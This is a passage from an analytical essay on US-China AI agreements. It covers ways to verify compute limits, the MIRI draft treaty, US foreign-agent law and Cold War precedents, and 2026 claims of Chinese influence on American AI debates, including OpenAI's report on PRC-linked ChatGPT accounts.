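This method exposes very little if it works properly, because the trusted cluster could report only whether the results matched, but if it fails, a network tap could give a rival the whole model. China would also worry about hidden functions in American chips, and the United States about Chinese tampering with them. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler method of recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence for other checks, but only about data centres that inspectors already know about.

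### People who might talk

A secret project also needs staff, who might report it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. Governments could also interview staff or rely on their own spies. A whistleblower can reveal almost any kind of violation, including research that uses hardly any chips, but may also reveal trade secrets unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep such reports private and narrow.

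A government can reduce the risk of whistleblowing by employing few people and choosing loyal ones. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, had at least 30,000 employees and ran for about 15 years before an insider exposed it. That is about one informer for every 450,000 years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff, about the number of people listed on DeepSeek's V3 paper, would have roughly a one-in-2,000 chance of exposure each year. One case is a poor basis for a rate, and Chinese AI researchers have far more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did. Still, whistleblowers seem more useful for deterring large projects than for finding small ones.

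### How big a secret training run would be

Suppose a government wants to train a model secretly in 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, a chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run therefore needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 200 MW, which is 20 times the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

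If the government trained the model over a full year, it would need only 40,000 chips and 55 MW, but satellites would still easily find a site that size. It could also spread the original 145,000 chips over 21 sites of just under 10 MW each. Those sites would be harder to detect, but the training would also be harder, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this would affect the same 100-day run.

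| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

The run drops below 10 MW after about two years and nine months. More efficient chips would bring that date forward.

A fixed threshold therefore gets weaker every year. If the agreement still banned only runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations after three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The governments could maintain the same limit on ability by lowering the threshold to 1.9 × 10²⁵, but inspectors would then have to find clusters of 5,400 chips. The threefold figure is an average of past progress, and future progress may slow down or suddenly speed up. Scher and colleagues mention that one invention,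 the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposed agreements and also concluded that, as the computation needed for a violation falls, inspectors lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose the ability to monitor known chips or track new ones. Yet the proposals cover monitoring known data centres in more detail than finding hidden ones.

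A data centre's owner might cheat without hiding the site, by understating how much of its chips' capacity it uses. If the owner of the 145,000 chips said they ran at 36% of capacity when they really ran at 40%, the difference would be enough for a secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 100 days. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a data centre should run as an unsolved problem.

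### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A council would run the agreement and oversee a technical body, with the United States and China as the council's first members. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

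The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Many existing models are above the limit, so the draft would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an old model further.

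This would block many useful models, although the technical body could make exceptions for things like medicine and self-driving cars. The authors defend the low limit by arguing that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But a low limit also means that much smaller training runs would be violations, and these are easier to hide. The times in the next table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The power figures use 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before.

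| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1 day | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Sometimes |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | No |

For this reason the draft requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

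The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the paper's own estimates. Its appendix allows up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, and according to the paper it is unclear how easily anyone could find clusters of 1,000. In the meantime, someone with 100 hidden chips could pass the training limit several times. However, the paper argues that sales records, whistleblowers and smuggling investigations still work for clusters too small for satellites to see.

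Inspectors would also check how the declared chips were used. One fairly simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. But this would only prevent training, and existing models could still run. The authors wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. If AI now helps to build its successors, as Amodei believes, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on, which the authors expect to be harder.

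The limits on research are the most controversial part. If algorithms kept improving, even home computers might eventually be dangerous, so the draft would restrict research on better training methods, on training spread over many small sites and on faster chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are essential to frontier development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking such limits, some of them aimed at secret projects. None of these measures would reliably catch a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues more or less concede.

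An even more serious objection is that a government could use these powers against researchers it disliked. The paper replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. That reply assumes superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who doubts this would expect the surveillance to do harm without being sure of any benefit.

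A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the agreement, is stricter because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

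Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep spying on each other, and a veto would look suspicious. The technical body would also have to give both governments all its information, which seems to include what developers submit about their training runs. If so, American companies would be showing their methods to Beijing. To limit the damage, the draft would have inspectors review code on site and forbid them to take data away.

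Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop a project to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The proposal cites the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, it faced sanctions rather than military strikes. It is hard to believe that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre under this provision, or that China would not retaliate if it did.

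A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to meet that condition. Stronger options include switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make leaving much harder, but they would also be an attractive target for hackers.

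### How soon the methods could be ready

Satellites, inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could all be used soon, and they would work best against large projects. Secure equipment for checking what chips are doing would take years to develop. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that security features able to resist a determined state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then add them to existing chips in another one or two years. The equipment would therefore be ready in three to seven years, although less secure versions might take only months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which would involve short-notice visits, tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

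If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, it will fall 27-fold in three years and more than 2,000-fold in seven. Monitoring equipment can still work fairly well, since it checks each chip regardless of how many a cheat would need. Hidden chips are the problem, because a cheat would need fewer of them each year. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the present hidden stock should shrink if inspectors track all new ones. Each year without tracking adds to the number inspectors would later have to find.

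Governments can do much of the preparation for verification before they agree on anything. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say the United States should speed up work on verification, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a way to test some of the methods now. The United States already wants to know whether its chips reach forbidden buyers, and checks for that purpose might later support an AI agreement. But Beijing may distrust tools that Washington first used to enforce export controls against China.

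### Agreements that need fewer checks

Sacks doesn't seem to think that every agreement with China needs verification. In *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* (Fox Business, May 2026), he said the two countries might agree on cyber standards because neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI. He also cited the 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear weapons as an earlier success. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance, but the understanding is still useful because each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

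As with the Cold War agreements, the need for checks depends mostly on what a cheat could gain. The estimates below are rough.

| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | Checks it would need | Are they possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Very little | Almost none | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Little | Almost none | Strong checks are not |
| Notice of very large training runs | Some surprise | Satellites and power records | Mostly |
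| Safety tests before release | A few months' head start | Access to the model and test records | Partly |
| A cap on the largest training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | A chip register, inspections and monitoring equipment | Only in part |
| A halt that includes research | Possibly a decisive lead | All of these, plus monitoring of researchers | No |

Safety test results are easier to check for open models than for closed ones. If a Chinese company says its open model can't help anyone make a pathogen, American researchers can download the model and repeat the test. This can show whether the reported result is true, but not whether the company tested the model before release. Chinese researchers can't do the same with a closed American model unless its developer gives them access.

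Advance notice of large training runs would be an easy way to test whether stricter limits might work. Scher and colleagues include it, along with confidential lists of data centres, among the early steps towards their full agreement. Each government could compare the other's notices with its own satellite images. If China left a 200 MW data centre off its list, the United States would probably notice and would have good reason not to sign a cap on training. Several years of accurate lists would be some evidence of good faith, but they wouldn't rule out a hidden 5 MW site.

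## What makes someone an agent of a foreign state

Critics of cooperation sometimes doubt the good faith of its American supporters as well as that of Beijing. They may call someone a Chinese agent for anything from taking orders from a consulate to sharing an opinion with Chinese diplomats. Foreign direction means that a foreign state decides what a person or group says or does, by order, request, payment or pressure. Convergence means reaching the same conclusion as a foreign state without its direction.

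Suppose two Americans each publish an article calling for the United States and China to slow AI development together. One wrote hers after reading about the attack on Hugging Face. The other got his text from a Chinese consulate and sent the final draft back for approval. The articles could be identical, so nobody could tell from reading them which author was an agent.

People often agree with foreign governments because governments take positions on so many subjects. Suppose China directs one in every 1,000 Americans who speak publicly about AI policy. All of these agents support some proposal that Beijing likes, and so do 30% of the other speakers. A supporter of the proposal then has about a one-in-300 chance of being an agent, which is higher than one in 1,000 but still very low. If only 1% of the others supported it, the chance would be about one in 11. Agreement with Beijing is therefore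 better evidence that someone is an agent when few other people hold the view. Keeping AI under human control is a very popular idea, so agreeing with Xi about it is almost no evidence.

### How a state gains influence

The simplest way for a state to direct an agent is to give orders. Eileen Wang, then mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal agent of China before she took office. According to Mondaq's *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty To Acting As A Chinese Agent*, she and an associate ran a website that looked like a local news site for Chinese Americans. Chinese officials sent them material to post. Wang made the changes the officials asked for and told them how many people had viewed the pages.

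States can also pay for advocacy, which is legal in the United States if the recipient discloses it. In May 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of secretly lobbying American officials for Venezuela's government and its state oil company in connection with a $50 million contract, according to an article by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq.

A state can covertly fund a group that already agrees with it, paying for more staff, events and advertising. The money may pass through a company or charity, and the people who receive it may not know where it came from. The group's opinions are still its own, but the public gets a false idea of how much support they have. Whether the state can also direct the group depends on how much the group needs the money. A group that gets 5% of its budget from one donor can easily refuse that donor's request, while a group that gets 60% may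 have to close if it refuses.

A foreign state can reward people with access, which is less obvious than paying them. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, told a House panel in September 2026 that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university, company or activist. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, he said Beijing instead cultivates relationships by offering access to markets, officials, research partners, data and funding. It can punish people who resist with visa restrictions, market pressure, intimidation and legal costs.

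The hardest case is someone who gets no instructions from any official. For example, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI companies needs a visa and willing interviewees. She might find that a popular Chinese model has very poor safeguards, and leave this out of her report because she wants to go back next year. In 2002, the China scholar Perry Link compared this kind of pressure to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake doesn't have to move, because the people below adjust their behaviour on their own.

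Open punishment of foreign scholars seems to be fairly rare. In a survey of more than 500 China scholars that Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex published in 2020, about 9% said the Chinese authorities had called them in for an informal talk in the previous ten years, and about 5% reported some difficulty getting a visa. But a few punishments can make many other people cautious, and a survey can't easily measure what they avoid writing.

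The researcher in this example is under foreign influence, but Beijing did not decide what went into her report and probably didn't know about the paragraph. If an official had told her that the paragraph might delay her visa, that would have been a request backed by a threat, which is much closer to direction. Without such a request, the best remedy is for her to disclose what access she depends on, and for people who don't need visas to study the same companies. American institutions can have a similar effect, since a researcher who needs an AI company's unreleased models may also hesitate to criticise that company.

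### FARA and Section 951

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propagandists. An agent must file a public statement listing its contracts, its payments and what it does for its foreign principal, the foreign person or body it works for. The agent must update the statement every six months and label the material it distributes. FARA does not forbid working for a foreign government.

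The Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* contains the statute, which defines an agent as anyone who acts as a foreign principal's employee or representative, or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one, and who also does certain kinds of work in the United States. One of these is "political activities", which include anything done to influence American officials or any part of the public on policy. An opinion article about AI would qualify as political activity, so disputes over AI advocacy are usually about whether the author was acting for a foreign principal.

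A second law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code (*Agents of foreign governments*), applies to someone who agrees to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. Registering under FARA also counts as notice.

| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent works for | A foreign government, party, company or other organisation, or almost anyone abroad | A foreign government or official |
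| What links them | An order, request, direction or control | An agreement to accept direction or control |
| Which activities count | Mainly politics, publicity, fundraising and dealing with US officials | Nearly any, apart from most legal commercial deals |
| Exemption for science | Yes, but only for non-political work | None |
| Longest prison term | Five years | Ten years |

The first row shows why a "foreign agent" under FARA may have nothing to do with a foreign state. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to the Justice Department that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, had tried to shape US policy without registering. His examples, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Senator Urges DOJ To Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), included co-hosting a conference on safety tests, sending comments to federal agencies and testifying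 at a Senate forum. GovAI has an American branch, but Cruz argued that foreigners really ran it. His letter was an accusation rather than a legal finding, and he did not need to claim that the British government was involved.

The exemption for science covers people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people lose the exemption if they also engage in political activities for the foreign principal, and anyone who claims an exemption must show that it applies.

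Suppose an American professor and a laboratory at Tsinghua University test whether models can deceive their users. The university counts as a foreign principal because it is a foreign organisation. If the professor only helps with the tests and publishes the results, the exemption should protect her even if she works at Tsinghua's request. If Tsinghua asks her to persuade senators to support a treaty and she agrees to do so on its behalf, she can no longer rely on the exemption. But if she decides for herself to tell the senators what she found, she is not acting as Tsinghua's agent and doesn't need an exemption, even if she says the same things.

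Section 951 has no exemption for scientists, but a request alone would not make the professor an agent. The professor would have to agree to operate under the direction or control of the Chinese government or one of its officials. Because Tsinghua is a public university, prosecutors might argue that the government was giving instructions through it, but they would have to prove this.

### How courts read "request"

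"Request" is the hardest word in FARA to interpret. Diplomats often ask Americans to support their countries' policies, and if every such conversation made the listener a foreign agent, much of Congress would have to register.

The main ruling is the Second Circuit's *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982). The committee raised money in the United States and had registered, under protest, as the agent of a group in Belfast. The government said the committee's real principal was the Irish Republican Army, and the court agreed, relying largely on letters from the committee's files. The committee argued that only someone under a principal's control could be an agent. The judges rejected this, but warned against reading the word "request" in the statute too broadly. They placed its meaning "somewhere between a command and a plea".

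Two things help show whether a request from a foreign principal makes someone its agent. One is whether the principal asked particular people. Americans who sent food to Italian earthquake victims in response to a general appeal did not become agents of Italy. The other is whether the principal asked for something specific, such as opposing a particular bill on Tuesday, rather than something vague, such as supporting peace.

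The court also discussed the example of a congressman who visits Turkey, hears its officials argue for policies that favour Turkey, and supports those policies when he gets home. He is not an agent, because the officials persuaded him and did not direct him. An American scientist who changed her mind about AI after a meeting in Shanghai would be in much the same position.

The Justice Department gave its own interpretation in *The Scope of Agency Under FARA* in May 2020. People do not have to register merely because they express views that suit a foreign country. There must be some sign that the foreign principal has power over them, or that they feel obliged to do what it asks. Besides the court's two tests, the department considers whether the principal paid or threatened the person, whether the person's own interests explain the activity, whether they believe what they are saying, and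 how close and regular the relationship is.

One of the department's examples is an importer, who has an obvious reason of his own to lobby against tariffs on Chinese goods. If he starts defending China's treatment of Tibetan monks, it is harder to see what he gains other than Beijing's favour.

A sincere advocate can still be a foreign agent, because lobbyists often agree with their clients. Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, may have sincerely wanted better relations between the United States and Libya, but after he accepted $220,000 from Libya, the Justice Department no longer considered his lobbying independent. The department also advised an American organisation to register because a foreign government provided 30% to 50% of its funding, even though its advocacy was meant to help Americans. By contrast, an advocate who wanted to lobby for the release of an American detained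 abroad did not have to register. His motives were humanitarian and he had no formal relationship with the foreign government, although that government might have benefited from the talks.

This still leaves many cases unclear. Covington's *FARA: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), a law firm's handbook, notes that the department looks for evidence of "tasking", meaning that the foreign principal gave the agent a job to do. A contract or a payment is strong evidence of agency, but someone can be an agent without either.

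### The notice of 16 September 2026

The Justice Department published a reminder about both laws on 16 September 2026. According to The Ritz Herald, it warned that people who act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or other foreign principal must register or face civil and criminal penalties. This could apply to someone who joins a public demonstration as an agent of a foreign power, intending to advance its propaganda or other goals. The department mentioned a maximum of five years in prison, although Section 951 allows ten.

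The department also promised not to "inhibit anyone's constitutionally protected right to free speech and free expression". It said that people's political associations, activities and beliefs would not improperly influence its decisions. The notice does not name any AI group.

Lawyers who advise on these laws mostly read the notice as a reminder that may lead to more prosecutions. Wiley Rein took this view the same day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. WilmerHale thought the reference to Section 951 might point to a particular interest in foreign governments. But *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), a podcast for the legal website Just Security, treated the announcement as unusual.

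The notice also seemed to depart from earlier policy. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under these laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and closed the FBI task force on foreign influence. But Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* reports that in September Trump told terrorism investigators to pursue FARA cases against certain non-profits and people with close foreign ties whom they suspected of supporting domestic terrorism.

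Some critics see the notice as a threat to people who disagree with the government. The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York that House Republicans had recently subpoenaed, thought the real targets were opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. In a statement that appears in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), the group accused the department of making agreement with a foreign government "grounds for suspicion of criminal activity".

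In *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) thought the notice targeted critics of AI. He acknowledged that the department had not identified any protests, and based his interpretation partly on posts from two days earlier in which Trump linked opposition to AI with China. But he described the notice as applying to anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, leaving out the condition that the person must be acting as an agent. By his description, a family protesting against a noisy data centre might have to notify the government if China also disliked the data centre. The actual notice would require this only if a foreign principal was behind their protest.

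The wording supports the lawyers' interpretation, but the critics have some reason to worry about how officials will use it. An investigation can be expensive and frightening even if no charges follow. In May 2026 a White House social media account suggested that the journalist Tim Miller should register as a foreign agent because he had shared a summary of an Iranian television report. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign Agent?* (2026) points out that this is far outside what FARA covers. The cases the department brings will be better evidence of its intentions than the notice. Charges based mainly on what people had said, rather than on payments or instructions, would support the critics over the lawyers.

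### Four Cold War precedents

The World Peace Council, which grew out of a peace congress in Paris in 1949, was under Soviet direction. The Soviet Union paid most of its costs, and in 1989 the council put the Soviet share at about 90%. It campaigned against American weapons and wars but did not condemn the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Afghanistan in 1979. Many people who signed its petitions sincerely wanted peace and did not know that the Soviet Union was funding it.

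In March 1950 the committee that later became the council launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban nuclear weapons. The next month, according to FARA.us, American activists founded the Peace Information Center, which circulated the appeal in the United States. Its chairman was the writer and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois. The Justice Department told the center to register under FARA, but it refused and closed later that year. In February 1951 a grand jury indicted Du Bois, who was 82, and four colleagues.

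At the trial that November, prosecutors showed that the center and the foreign committee had the same aims and had distributed the same petition, but not that the center had acted as the committee's agent. The judge acquitted the defendants without sending the case to the jury. The acquittal shows that spreading a message from a Soviet-backed organisation was not enough to make someone its agent, even at the height of American fear of communism, though it doesn't prove that there was no hidden link. The State Department still refused Du Bois a passport for several years afterwards.

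In 1961, the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a report that treated the Pugwash conferences, a series of scientists' meetings that helped shape arms control, largely as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. There were some grounds for concern. Moscow controlled which Soviet scientists could attend, and Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first meeting, had accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, later acknowledged that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, though he thought most were genuine scientists.

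This evidence is about the Soviet delegates and a donor, and it shows little about who decided what the American delegates said. The Americans who later argued at Pugwash for limits on missile defences are very unlikely to have been following Moscow's orders, since the Soviet government still opposed such limits.

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982, President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate it. The House Intelligence Committee published the FBI's findings on the matter in March 1983. The FBI found that the Soviet Union was trying to influence the movement, partly through the American Communist Party and groups linked to the World Peace Council. But it did not believe that the Soviet Union had achieved a dominant role, or that it directly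 controlled or manipulated the movement. Reagan was wrong to suggest that Soviet influence explained why the movement existed.

### Six questions to ask about an accusation

These cases and the legal tests suggest six questions to ask when someone accuses an advocate of US-China coordination of being a Chinese agent.

| Question | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Large or hidden payments from a state give it power over the group | That the money changed the group's views |
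| Who decides? | Instructions, or drafts sent for approval, are close to proof of direction | That a group without such records is independent |
| What does the group disclose? | Hiding a foreign tie suggests that someone expected trouble if it came out | That an open group is independent, since registered lobbyists are open too |
| Does it also oppose Beijing's interests? | Opposition that really hurts Beijing is hard to explain if Beijing is in charge | That a silent group is an agent, or that mild criticism is sincere |
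| Does it ask the same of both states? | Limits that would bind China suggest an aim of its own | That the limits would affect both states equally |
| Did its view come before the contact? | An earlier view did not come from the contact | That Beijing has no influence over the group now |

The first two questions matter most because they are about the relationship itself. Payment is usually easier to trace than a conversation, but its significance depends on the amount and the source. A policy institute that receives $2 million a year is likely to depend on the money, while someone who accepts a $2,000 plane ticket to a conference in Shanghai is not. The source could be the Chinese government, a Chinese company, or an American donor who does business in China. A donor's own sympathies don't show that Beijing chose how to spend the money.

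A group may have an honest reason to keep the names of Chinese participants private, because publicity could get them into trouble at home. It could still publicly name its funders and explain who writes its statements, which would answer many of a critic's reasonable questions.

Opposition to Beijing is useful evidence that a group is independent only if Beijing would mind it. The World Peace Council could call for peace in general without bothering Moscow, but it could not condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. For a group working on AI, support for tighter US chip controls would be a comparable test, because Beijing badly wants Washington to lift them. But many groups have no position on chips because they work on something else, so their silence is weak evidence that they act for Beijing.

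The freeze movement did well on the last two questions. It asked both superpowers to stop, and the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg had drafted its founding proposal by 1980, before the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed a freeze on medium-range missiles in Europe in February 1981. Reagan's officials still argued that an equal freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in some weapons. Even if they were right, that would not show that Moscow wrote the proposal. One-sided campaigning can also be innocent, since Americans have much more influence over Congress than over the Chinese government and may not bother to lobby both.

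If someone expressed an opinion before a state began supporting them, that is good evidence that the opinion didn't come from the state, but the state may have chosen to support them because they already agreed with it. A researcher who called for a treaty in 2015 and began taking Chinese government money in 2025 would still have to explain what the money was for.

A careful intelligence service could help its agent do well on most of these questions, for example by telling the agent to criticise Beijing occasionally. Investigators can sometimes overcome this by examining bank records and private messages, as they did with the Irish committee's letters. Journalists and members of Congress often have only a group's publications and public accounts, which may answer the last four questions but seldom show who gave the orders.

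## The accusations of 2026 and the evidence for them

Most of those who alleged Chinese influence over American AI debates in 2026 had only public evidence. Their claims were about two subjects: a Senate panel on catastrophic risk, and opposition to data centres. Some critics treated these as a single campaign, although nearly all the evidence of Chinese activity is about data centres.

### The Sanders panel

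On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a 75-minute public discussion called "The Existential Threat of AI" at the US Capitol. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal joined him in person. Two Chinese experts joined by video: Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan. A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed broader rules.

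In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Tegmark put the risk that civilisation ends at well above 20% if companies continue unregulated. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as a sandwich shop must. He argued that the United States and China could cooperate without trusting each other, because neither government wants an AI system to overthrow it. Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acts. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of will, and that the US government had never seriously asked China to stop.

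Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe, and that perfect safety may be mathematically impossible. But he disagreed with Krueger about where this would lead, because he thought a superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic". Xue was the least alarming of the four. He called international efforts fragmented and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a US-China race, proposed "safe zones" for joint work on safety, and wanted both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI.

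Neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centres or export controls. Zeng did support stopping superintelligence, and said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a public statement calling for this. But such a halt would apply to Chinese companies too.

Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry, and Zeng is a member. Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Sanders mentioned the committee when he introduced them, but not Xue's role as counsellor. Their state posts are a good reason to treat what they say about Chinese policy with caution. When Xue described China's regulation as balanced, nobody on the panel asked why it places no duties on developers based on their models' dangerous abilities.

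### The objections and Sanders's reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about child safety and jobs, but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan objected that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. He thought it was wrong to give China a say in American AI policy while it was shutting American companies out of its own AI industry.

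Others went further. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026), Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes Bitcoin in Washington, called the event "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution replied in the same article that American and Chinese officials and experts had held high-level discussions before.

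Sanders answered that day, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He added that competition with China didn't rule out cooperating to make AI safe.

Two weeks later, Bessent himself was in Beijing discussing AI with Chinese officials. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported his announcement that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. The official dialogue grew out of that summit.

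This doesn't quite contradict what Bessent had said about Sanders. He had objected to foreigners advising Americans on their own rules, and he could reasonably say that a government negotiating with a rival is different from a senator asking the rival's advisers for their views. He also said in Beijing that the United States had to keep its lead, and that China wanted to talk because of it. In June he still said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

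But Bessent's talks weaken the broader suspicion that discussing AI safety with Chinese experts is a sign of Chinese influence. A protocol that both governments agree on is also a standard that the United States has not set alone. By 18 September, a group of House Democrats was openly calling for more such talks (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

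### The covert accounts

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In one case they asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results beside links to genuine news. OpenAI thinks the group's members worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.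 The members had also asked ChatGPT for insults against Chinese dissidents, which fits that explanation.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised US trade and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi. One of them called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood the internet with coordinated comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

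Neither campaign reached many people. OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. It put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale for how far such operations spread, and most of the posts it found got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centres, and related accounts had targeted it, so it had reasons to make the threat sound serious. That makes its finding of little reach more believable.

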